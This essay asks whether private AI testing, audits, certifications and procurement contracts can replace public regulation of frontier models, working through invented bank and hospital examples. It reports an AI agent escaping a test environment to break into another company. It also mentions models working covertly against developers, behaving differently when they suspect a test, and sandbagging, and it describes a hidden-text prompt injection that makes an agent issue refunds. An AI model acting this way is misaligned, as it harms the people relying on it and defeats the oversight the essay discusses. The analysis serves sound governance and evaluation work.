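# Can private testing and corporate procurement standards replace public regulation of frontier AI models?

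## What private testing would have to replace

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a handful of companies build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance on broad tests trails the best by no more than a year. Businesses and public bodies across the economy now use these models, mostly knowing little about how the developer trained them or what its own checks found. Many therefore run their own tests, ask suppliers for certificates or write safety conditions into contracts, while a growing industry of specialists tests the models for developers. All of this is private activity. Public regulation means binding rules under law, with public powers to obtain information, stop an activity and punish breaches. Whether private activity can replace public rules depends a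 good deal on what the rules are for and what "replace" means.

### Who does what

When a hospital group wants a chatbot to draft replies to patients' letters, the company that trained the underlying model is the developer. The hospital group is the buyer, even if it buys from a smaller firm that has built a product on the model. Before signing, the hospital does vendor testing, which means it tries the product on a few hundred old letters or pays someone else to do so. It may also require suppliers to have a particular certificate or test result, or to accept a particular contract term. Each such requirement is a procurement standard.

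Several other parties are involved besides these two. An evaluator tests what the model can do and how it behaves. An auditor checks the developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that outsiders cannot normally see. A certifier formally states that a product or organization meets a named standard. The regulator is the public body with legal powers over the developer. Bystanders are people who did not build, buy or use the system. If a criminal uses the same model to break into a different hospital's network, the patients there are bystanders, and any harm to them is third-party harm.

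Evaluations, audits and certifications check different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. An evaluator gives the model 200 requests for help with breaking into computer networks and counts how many it fulfils. The result concerns only that version of the model. The company's policy requires the safety team to sign off before any release, so an auditor reads the sign-off records, compares dates, interviews staff and reports whether the company followed the policy. A certifier examines the management system, meaning the standing duties, risk reviews and record-keeping through which the company runs its AI work, and issues a certificate if the system meets a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

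A company can pass one of these checks and fail another. It might hold the certificate and follow its release procedure, yet ship a model that fulfils 60 of the 200 requests, because the procedure set no limit on how many it could fulfil. Or the model might refuse all 200, but nobody at the company could say who decided to release it.

Nor does a result carry over easily from one use to another. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined, and that the report should list what the evaluator left out. The developer's network-intrusion test tells the hospital very little about letters to patients. A buyer can easily miss this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake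 a favorable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement of the system. (Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, and so has an interest in stricter rules about who may perform them.)

People in the field use these terms more loosely than they are defined here. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measurements of organizations as well as models, and "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for all such methods. "Assurance" is the general name for evaluations, audits and certifications that give others grounds for confidence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as a way to show that AI systems are trustworthy. In *Making Sense of the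 AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) argues that vague terms do practical damage because they let a company complete checks that look rigorous but miss the real risks. Bogen suggests asking how broad each method is and how independent the people applying it are.

Some outside testing serves mainly to help the developer, not to check it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, lists providing extra expertise and adding staff during busy periods among the purposes of outside assessment. This work is useful, but it is different from testing whether the developer's safety claims are true.

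### Five functions of regulation

**A minimum level of safety.** A regulator can set a minimum that binds every developer. Private bodies often write technical standards, but as Hadfield and Freedman point out in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, a voluntary standard binds only those who opt in, so a careless developer can undercut a careful one. To set a real minimum, a private body would have to control something every developer needs, such as insurance or the business of nearly all large buyers. It would also have to show what entitles it to choose the level. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic, one of the developers, under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator can estimate whether a model poses such a risk, but testing cannot establish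 whether 50 deaths is the right threshold. Hadfield and Freedman call the lack of public say in such choices a "democratic deficit", and distinguish it from the "technical deficit" of governments that know too little about the technology.

**Information.** A regulator with the usual powers can demand records and punish a refusal, while a private evaluator sees only what its contract allows. Kalkar and colleagues find that frontier developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays for it and what becomes public. A private body would need a contractual right to named records and people, and a penalty for refusal that is worse for the developer than disclosure. A very large buyer might obtain those terms, but a single hospital will not. Public auditors can also fail to get the data they need. Kalkar and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency,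 which depended on an outside software developer for data requests, failed to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely data.

**Verification.** Private bodies already check whether companies' claims are true, though for now a good part of what they verify rests on the company's word. To do this work they need skill, access, independence from the company and freedom to report bad news. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance, which measure how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by it. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the top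 two levels not yet feasible.

**Stopping an activity.** A regulator can order a developer to halt. Private parties have weaker means: an evaluator can publish a warning if its contract permits, an insurer can withdraw cover, and buyers can stop paying. These measures mainly affect sales, but a developer can also run a model internally without selling it, and Brundage and colleagues stress that harm can arise that way too. To stop an activity, a private body would need a contractual right to veto both release and internal use, and the developer would have to be unable to cancel the contract to escape a veto. Kalkar and colleagues do not want verifiers to hold this power. In their scheme, findings are "evidence, not verdicts", and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about them.

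**Punishment and compensation.** A buyer with a good contract can get its money back, but a bystander has no contract and must go to court, which is a public institution. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1983) identifies four factors that affect whether the threat of a lawsuit controls dangerous behavior well enough or direct regulation works better: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether whoever caused the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would actually sue, and what each system costs to run.

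Invented figures show why ability to pay matters so much. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected payment is only $20 million a year, or $10 million if victims sue in only half of such cases. A developer that considered only its legal bill would then spend at most $10 million a year to remove a risk that costs society $200 million a year. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages a court would award, so the prospect of paying does not deter it adequately. To compensate bystanders, a private scheme would need a fund large enough for the worst case and a rule that gave them a claim on it. To punish developers, it would also need a sanction that reached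 companies outside its membership.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

When someone proposes private testing as a substitute for regulation, the proposal may be for replacement, delegation or a stopgap.

Replacement means that no statute sets safety duties for frontier models, and private testing, contracts, reputation and buyers' choices take the place of law. Ordinary courts would usually remain, so even this version depends on public authority for compensation. Private bodies would have to perform all five functions adequately, or defenders of replacement would have to show that some of them are unnecessary for frontier AI.

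Under delegation, private testing carries out a law. The legislature imposes the duty and private firms do the inspecting. Illinois enacted an audit law of this kind in 2026, and some proposals would have independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies usually licensed by the state, check developers' safety practices. The private firms need to be good at verification. The state still sets the minimum standard, can order a halt and imposes penalties, and it lends the inspectors its power to obtain information.

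Private testing is a stopgap when it is used only until a law exists. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 could be read this way, since its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A stopgap can be worth having even if it is patchy, but its defenders need to explain what will end it.

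A person can accept replacement, delegation or a stopgap and reject the other two. Hadfield and Freedman want delegation to licensed IVOs and reject replacement. (Freedman heads Fathom, an organization that promotes IVOs.) They are also uneasy about stopgaps, because voluntary self-regulation can reduce political support for binding rules. Brundage and colleagues also reject replacement, writing that auditing complements regulation and "doesn't replace" it, but they are friendlier to early voluntary practice, which they expect to influence what later law can realistically require. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, records a comment from the trade association TechNet that mandating independent audits would be premature. That comment opposes delegation for now, but it is compatible with a stopgap and doesn't imply support for replacement. The Business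 Roundtable, an association of chief executives, came closer to replacement when it asked the government to let industry assess itself. Someone could even favor replacement and oppose delegation, believing that a legal duty to buy audits guarantees auditors customers and makes this year's checklist hard to change by writing it into law.

The distinction also affects what evidence can show. If an outside evaluator finds a dangerous flaw before release, that supports delegation, because it shows that private firms can inspect models. It supports replacement only if something also made the developer fix the flaw.

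### The two cases at their strongest

Supporters of private testing can first point out that few people can examine a frontier model competently, and that governments, as Brundage and colleagues observe, have persistent trouble hiring and keeping them. The pace of releases makes this worse. Kalkar and colleagues put the average interval between releases at the leading developers at about two months, so a test written into law would be out of date before the law took effect, whereas a private evaluator can change its methods with each model. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes an essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous." Rigid rules also cost money whether or not they make anyone safer. The US Chamber of Commerce told the NTIA that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands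 of dollars, an expense that would burden small firms most. Buyers have their own money and reputations at risk, which gives them a reason to pay for tests that find real faults. And if many private bodies share the work, no single authority controls the oversight of a very powerful technology, which Brundage and colleagues count as an advantage of private auditors under public supervision.

Critics first object that the developer usually picks the tester and often pays, which gives a tester who hopes for more work a reason to be agreeable. Familiarity can have the same effect without payment. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called seating auditors among a developer's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Testers also cannot compel a developer to cooperate, and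 the developer that most needs inspecting is the least likely to volunteer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Bystanders are the hardest to protect through private testing. The hospital tests for errors that would hurt its patients or cost it money, so a model that drafts excellent letters is a good purchase for the hospital even if it also helps a stranger attack a power grid. The people who depend on the grid had no part in that contract, and after an attack they might find that the developer could pay only a fraction of their losses.

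## How companies that buy AI test it, and whose risks they test for

A mid-sized bank wants an AI agent to answer its customers' messages. An agent takes actions as well as writing text, and this one may look up balances, cancel lost cards and refund fees of up to $50. The bank buys it from a software firm, the supplier, which built it on a frontier model that it rents from a developer. So the bank has a contract with the supplier and none with the developer, and this limits what the bank can find out and demand at nearly every step. (The bank is invented, and so are all the figures about it below.)

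### Questions and certificates

The bank's security team starts by sending the supplier a questionnaire. The team asks which model and version the agent runs on, where the supplier stores customers' messages, who can read them, whether anyone trains models on them, and what has gone wrong in the past two years. The bank has to trust the supplier's answers, and there are some things the supplier doesn't know. If the bank asks how the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities, for example, the supplier can only pass on what the developer has told it or published. AI developers rarely let outsiders check whether their software is reliable, secure and free of harmful bias, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*.

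The bank asks for certificates and auditors' reports as firmer evidence. It will probably ask about SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, which people often list together although they cover quite different things.

A SOC 2 report covers a supplier's controls over its information systems. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, publishes the criteria, and licensed independent accountants apply them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). For example, if a supplier's rule is that employees who leave lose access to customer data within a day, the accountant takes a sample of people who left and compares their departure dates with the dates they lost access. For a "Type 2" report, the accountant checks that such controls worked over a period of months, not just that they existed on one day. The bank has good reason to want this, since the supplier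 will hold its customers' messages. But the accountant doesn't question the agent, so a supplier with a clean SOC 2 report can still sell an agent that invents interest rates. Sensiba, an audit firm promoting a rival service, likewise writes in *AI Accuracy* that SOC reports concentrate on IT controls and don't check an AI system's accuracy or bias. The AICPA is now revising the criteria, with comments open until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

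ISO/IEC 42001 is more relevant to the bank's concern because it is about AI. But its certificate covers the duties, reviews and records of the supplier's management system, not how the agent behaves when a customer is angry, confused or lying.

Only AIUC-1 involves testing the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They cover dangers that SOC 2 omits, such as prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that someone has planted in text it reads. An auditor visits once a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. According to Schellman, the audit firm that Desai runs, AIUC tests the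 agent against thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the evidence and writes the report. According to KPMG, which has had an agent of its own certified, certified products include Fin, a customer-service agent of roughly the kind the bank wants.

The bank still needs to check what an AIUC-1 certificate covers. Zeltser points out that the framework doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data connections. The supplier in our example might have certified a version that answers questions but can't issue refunds. The certificate would be genuine but wouldn't cover the feature most likely to cost the bank money. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, since the certificate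 reflects only the annual audit. Desai adds that a buyer should know whether the assessors had the right expertise. The Cloud Security Alliance, which keeps a public registry of suppliers' security credentials, now lets certified suppliers display an AIUC-1 "trustmark" in their listings. The trustmark doesn't show any of these details, but a purchasing officer in a hurry may well rely on it alone.

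A weakness in the society area matters more for bystanders. Zeltser singles out safety and society as areas of judgment where a supplier can meet the requirements with documentation alone. So society, the part of the certificate that deals most with effects beyond the buyer, is also one of the parts where the bank can be least sure that anyone tested anything.

Because the three schemes overlap so little, some suppliers get all three. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, announced an AIUC-1 certificate in addition to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests. It is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027. This would be an improvement for the bank, because it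 would get evidence about the supplier's internal controls and the agent's behavior together, and the evidence on behavior would never be more than a few months old. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners describe the offering as the first comprehensive independent review of "business risk" from AI systems and agents. That label is accurate, because the review mainly covers risks to businesses.

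It is hard to tell from the accounting profession's statements how many buyers go beyond reading SOC reports and run their own tests. "Most organizations already rely on SOC reports to validate their systems," said Robertson of CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, in Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI*. That is an impression with no survey behind it, from a body whose members sell the reports, and it covers only reliance on someone else's examination, not buyers' own testing.

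### Testing the agent on the bank's own work

The bank in our example runs its own tests. For the acceptance test, staff take 500 past conversations, remove the names and describe a good way to handle each one. Before seeing any results, they set the pass mark, which requires the agent to handle at least 94% of the conversations acceptably and never move money wrongly. The agent handles 476 of the 500 acceptably (95.2%), but in two of the 24 failures it refunds a fee that the customer never paid. It therefore fails, the supplier adjusts it, and the bank tests it again with fresh conversations.

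How much a test reveals depends on how it is set up. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends comparing response times and the cost of each completed task as well as the quality of the answers, and warns against testing at a separate demonstration address. The service that customers will use includes the supplier's instructions, filters and connections to the bank's records, any of which can change what the model does. The paper also recommends that the buyer keep control of the test cases and the method for judging answers. A supplier that knew the 500 test conversations could tune the agent to them. Even an agent that passes every test may have rare faults, since a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations will most likely not show up in 500.

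Acceptance tests use ordinary customers, but for adversarial testing the bank hires people to misuse the agent. Over two weeks, they try to make it reveal a stranger's balance, promise a mortgage rate that the bank doesn't offer, or issue the same $50 refund forty times. One tester uploads a disputed bill containing an instruction to refund every fee on the account, written in white text on a white background so that a human reader won't see it. The agent follows the instruction, and the supplier has to fix the flaw before the bank will sign.

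Like the hospital that wanted help with its letters, the bank doesn't ask whether the underlying model would help a stranger attack a power grid. The supplier has set up the agent to decline anything unrelated to banking, and two weeks is barely enough time to test how it handles refunds.

### What the contract can secure

Test results describe the agent only on the day of the test, so the bank uses the contract to hold the supplier to that performance afterwards. A warranty is a promise by the supplier, for instance that the agent will not disclose one customer's data to another, and the bank can claim damages if the supplier breaks it. A liability cap limits those damages. If the bank pays $1.2 million a year, the cap equals one year's fees, and the agent misquotes loan terms to thousands of customers at a cost of $4 million to put right, the bank recovers at most $1.2 million and loses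 at least $2.8 million. Audit rights let the bank inspect the supplier's records or run tests during the contract, but they do not let it inspect the developer.

Notice of changes is the hardest term to secure. The developer updates its models and the supplier updates its instructions, and either update can change the agent while its name stays the same. Buyers have had a public example of such terms since autumn 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, issued a standard clause for contracts involving large language models. Zava recommends that private buyers borrow the clause's structure but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

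Under the clause, a contractor that replaces a model must use reasonable efforts to give the customer access to the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major change and 15 for a minor one. Thirty days would be enough for our bank to run its 500 conversations through the replacement and review the results. A contractor must also report, within seven days, any material change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes it less truthful, and must describe the change and how it was evaluated. Zava notes that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. If the bank's supplier took five weeks to notice that an update had made the agent less reliable at checking identities, the bank could run the faulty agent for six weeks without the supplier breaching the notice rule. The clause also gives the customer the right to run its own automated tests on the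 deployed system.

The clause also overrides conflicting terms in the contractor's other documents, including those that users accept by clicking a button, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Such a term would be valuable to any buyer. Without it, a bank that negotiates good terms could face a dispute over which terms apply if an employee clicks "I agree" on a different set.

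### After launch

Once the agent is live, the bank reads a sample of conversations every week and tracks total refunds, complaints and cases that the agent hands to a human. A jump in refunds is often the earliest sign that something has changed. To find out what changed, the bank needs records of what the agent did between the customer's message and the reply. The GSA clause calls for contractors to provide a summary of these steps, including which model handled the request and which documents the agent retrieved, as far as the system records them. The summary is, in the clause's words, "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An investigator at the bank could learn that the agent read a particular page before quoting the wrong fee, but would still have to guess why it chose that page over the correct one.

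Eventually the developer retires the model. Zava is a current example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told its customers that it would withdraw one version of its Claude Sonnet model on November 30, which gave them 61 days to move to the successor. OpenAI had scheduled its own testing tool to shut down the same day. A company that used that tool to compare models would have had to rebuild its tests during the weeks when it needed them.

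When its model is retired like this, our bank reruns the 500 conversations on the successor. The new model handles 485 acceptably, which is better than before, but it no longer asks for a second proof of identity before it cancels a card. The bank can insist that the supplier fix this, and the supplier can probably do so with new instructions. But the bank cannot keep the old model, so if the fix fails, its only remaining option is to switch the agent off.

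### Losses that fall on other people

Almost every check in this purchase guards against a loss to the bank, though many also protect other people. The bank's customers are not party to its contract with the supplier, but the bank tests carefully for harm to them because they can complain, sue or take their money elsewhere. People with no connection to the bank can do at most some of these things, and with much more difficulty.

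Suppose the agent has a defect that lets an outsider take control of it and send fraudulent payment requests in the bank's name to people who bank elsewhere. In this invented example, the expected loss is $2 million for the bank, mostly from clean-up and embarrassment, and $50 million for the recipients. A $5 million test would find the defect and let the supplier remove it.

| Millions of dollars (invented) | The bank | Outsiders | Everyone |
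|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Expected losses avoided | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| Net gain from testing | −3 | 50 | 47 |

The test is worth more to society than it costs, but the bank would lose money by paying for it. Better information wouldn't help, because the bank could know every number in the table and still turn the test down. Concern for its reputation wouldn't help either, because the $2 million already includes reputational damage.

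The result depends on the law. If courts made the bank pay some share *s* of the outsiders' losses, testing would save it 2 + 50*s* million dollars, and the test would pay for itself once 2 + 50*s* exceeded 5, which happens when *s* is above 6%. So a fairly weak threat of lawsuits would be enough, provided the victims could trace the fraud to the bank's agent and the law held the bank responsible. But many of the harms people fear from frontier models would not come through the bank's agent. When a criminal rents the same underlying model directly from the developer and uses it to attack a hospital, the bank's share is zero, as it should be, because the bank did nothing wrong. Victims would have to sue the criminal or the developer.

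Buyers could also share the cost of a test. If ten banks use the same defective agent and each stands to lose $2 million, they could together avoid $20 million in losses by paying $500,000 each for a $5 million test. But each bank would save more if the other nine paid, so the test may never happen. Certification partly solves this problem, because the supplier can pay for one test and recover the cost through the fees it charges all its customers. It works only if the defect would cost the buyers more in total than the test. With two banks instead of ten, the buyers would lose $4 million in total, so a $5 million test would not be worth paying for however they split the cost, even though the outsiders still stand to lose $50 million.

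Defenders of private testing often answer with the example of UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, a private certifier whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay UL to test what they sell, and the mark has kept people's trust. Weil, a law professor, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that this works because of who gets hurt. The person who buys a toaster is usually the person whom a faulty toaster would burn. Shoppers therefore want safe toasters, manufacturers want a mark that shoppers believe, and UL has to test properly to keep the mark believable. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who neither buy nor use it. Weil's example is an AI model that attacks some other company without harming its own developer or user. Customers' demand for safety is then too weak a signal, and a mark that customers are happy with may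 do little for everybody else. (Weil would rather make developers carry liability insurance.)

The contrast is a matter of degree, since a toaster fire can spread to the flat next door and some AI failures hurt the buyer first. Many measures that protect buyers also protect strangers. Weil says something similar about insurance, arguing that tighter security, stronger containment and closer monitoring reduce ordinary losses and also make the worst cases less likely. When the bank's testers got the supplier to fix the trick with white text, they made the agent harder for anyone to hijack, including people who would have used it against strangers. But this protection is a by-product, and it reaches outsiders only where their danger coincides with the buyer's. When a paying customer asks for help with a network intrusion and is delighted with the answer, the danger falls entirely on outsiders.

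### Governments as buyers

A government could rationally pay for the $5 million test, because the people who would lose the $50 million are largely its own citizens. It also buys on a scale that lets it set terms for many suppliers. If a supplier finds one safe product cheaper to maintain than two versions, private buyers and bystanders also benefit. Government purchasing is the best reply to the argument from third-party harm, and it needs no new statute on AI safety. It stretches the idea of private ordering, since a public body writes the terms, but those terms bind only companies that want to sell to the government.

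In practice, the US government asks for something rather different. Two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in 2025 set the general policy. M-25-22 covers buying AI, and Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* highlights its emphasis on systems developed and produced in the United States. M-25-21 protects some outsiders by requiring agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, meaning AI on which an agency bases decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This covers someone whose benefits claim goes through an AI system, but not a hospital that a criminal attacks with the same model, because that danger doesn't come from the agency's use.

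The GSA clause went through three versions in 2026. The March draft was titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). The June revision changed the title to "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA announced the final text on September 28, according to Covington, and it took effect on October 19. The later title fits because most of the requirements for contractors cover who may see the government's information, what contractors may use it for and how they delete it when the contract ends.

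A few of the terms could help outsiders. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend its own use of the model at any time. With the seven-day notice of weakened guardrails, a federal agency might well be among the first to learn that a popular model had become more willing to help with break-ins, and could then stop using it. But the developer could keep selling the model to everyone else, and would not have to notify our bank.

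Suppliers also bargained over the terms. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft, over its treatment of open-source AI and its "unbiased AI principles" among other things (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The final version almost entirely drops the phrase about unbiased principles, and it requires contractors only to make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor's liability for decommissioning the system is capped at 25% of the order, or $2 million on an $8 million order. But GSA also removed the June draft's limit on suspensions, which could last only until the contractor dealt with the problem. A mid-sized bank is unlikely to get guarantees if one of the largest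 buyers in the world has to settle for reasonable efforts.

A government can use its purchasing power for any purpose it likes, and safety for bystanders is only one candidate. In October 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers new guidance on AI to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A government can even use its purchasing power to seek fewer limits on a product. Earlier in the year the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company disputed terms that would have allowed "all lawful purposes". That dispute is the background to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. An administration with other priorities could write a clause requiring tests for harm to outsiders, and the next one could delete it. GSA issued the present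 clause as a deviation from its regulations, so the agency can rescind it without going through Congress.

### Where a buyer has no leverage

Buyers discipline suppliers by threatening to leave, but the threat is weak when there are so few frontier developers to choose from. Of the $1.2 million our bank pays each year, perhaps $200,000 reaches the developer. If the bank demanded that the developer test its model for help with network intrusion, and left when the developer refused, the developer would lose $200,000 and the bank would have to choose among a few rivals that might refuse as well. The supplier between them can't do much either. The GSA clause reflects this. When another company controls a model's retirement, the clause requires the contractor only to pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide access to the successor.

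Buyers can gain influence by acting together. According to KPMG, more than 250 security leaders from large American companies belong to the consortium that helps shape AIUC-1. A developer would notice a demand from all of them. But they are there to protect their own companies' security, so acting together gives them more power to demand what each company already wanted.

When a developer uses a model only internally, there is no buyer to send a questionnaire, run an acceptance test or sign a contract that the developer could breach. The same goes for internal use of a product that is on sale, if the developer runs it under different conditions, for example with its safeguards turned down for an experiment. In July 2026 an OpenAI system got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weil attributes the incident to weakened safeguards and breached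 containment. Customers test a product in the form they will use, and a purchase like the bank's would not have let them inspect the conditions inside OpenAI's test.

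## How outside evaluators examine a frontier model and its developer

Developers sometimes let outside evaluators inspect their internal work, which customers cannot do. Until recently, this access usually covered only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research tests whether models work covertly against their developers, and it wants evaluators to have much more access. How much evaluators can find, and how much of it the public learns, depends on the terms of their access.

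### From scope to publication

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives criminals no real help breaking into computer networks, and asks an evaluator to check the claim before release.

The evaluator and developer first agree on the scope, and a scope that is too narrow can produce a finding that is true but misleading. Developers run many versions of a model at once, including versions customized for particular customers and internal versions with broader permissions. An evaluator that tests only the public chatbot may find that it behaves well and miss a dangerous version used by staff. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that the auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company. They also give the example of a developer that guards its public product well but leaves the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model,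 on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the product's safeguards. They therefore want auditors to consider a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together. At present, developers have most of the control over scope. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

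Once the developer has provided accounts and documents, the evaluator might begin by rerunning some of the developer's own tests, usually those with surprising results or results close to a danger threshold. This can expose plain mistakes, such as a scoring program that counts half-answers as refusals. It requires a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Forum admits are often difficult to get. The evaluator should also check whether each test measures the right thing, because rerunning a badly designed test only repeats the error. Many tests of hacking ability, for example, are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model searches for a hidden string of text. A model might do well at them because it is good at puzzles, yet be unable to attack a real network. Finally, the evaluator tries its own methods, including tricks that a criminal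 might use to get past the safeguards. It has to repeat all these tests because the same input can produce different outputs by chance, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains.

Meanwhile other members of the team read records and interview staff. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Existing documents are useful because nobody wrote them to impress an evaluator. But they mostly describe how a safeguard should work, and evaluators may have to talk to staff to learn that some of them ignore it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

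The developer then reads the draft. It has good reason to, since the evaluator may have misunderstood something or be about to publish instructions for defeating a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. The developer may also fix a fault before publication, which is good for safety, but the published report can then describe a better-run company than the one the evaluator examined.

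### What each kind of access makes possible

Suppose an evaluator sends the public product 200 requests for help with network intrusion and gets 200 refusals. The model may be unable to help, it may be able to help but trained to refuse, or it may produce answers that a separate filter blocks. With only public access, the evaluator can't tell which explanation is right, and so can't tell what would happen if the filter failed.

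Next the developer provides access through a programming interface that lets the evaluator turn the filter off. Without the filter, the model fulfils 60 of the 200 requests. The developer's claim might still be true of the product, but it clearly depends on the filter. If the evaluator can also read the reasoning that the model writes before answering, the evaluator may learn why the model refused the other 140, for instance because it treated the requests as a possible test.

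An evaluator with the weights can retrain the model slightly so that it stops refusing requests. The retrained model fulfils 130 requests, which is a better estimate of how many the model would fulfil for someone who stole the weights. The evaluator can also study the model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

Training records might show that 80 of the 200 requests appeared almost word for word in the training data, each paired with a refusal. The model's refusals of those 80 would then reveal little about how it would treat a request it had never seen. Records of computing power might reveal an undisclosed large training run. An engineer might mention in conversation that the company turns the filter off for one big customer, which testing the supplied model would not have uncovered.

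Deeper access can also turn up evidence that clears a developer. The company's records might include a trial in which novices followed answers like the 60 that look alarming, and none of them got into a network.

Developers reasonably worry that secrets they share with an evaluator could be stolen from it. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it counts both incidents as near-misses. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the evaluator's team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

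### The four assurance levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much access the auditors had, and the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues are meant to show this.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors see | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff; the company's written statements | Whether that system has certain faults, if the company's statements are true |
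| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of training data and logs; computing records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Whether the company's account agrees with a sample of its records |
| 3, high | Several years | The full internals of every model; detailed logs; anything else that concerns them | Whether there are subtle errors, with some protection against deliberate deception |
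| 4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and governance in full | Whether the company is deceiving them about anything important |

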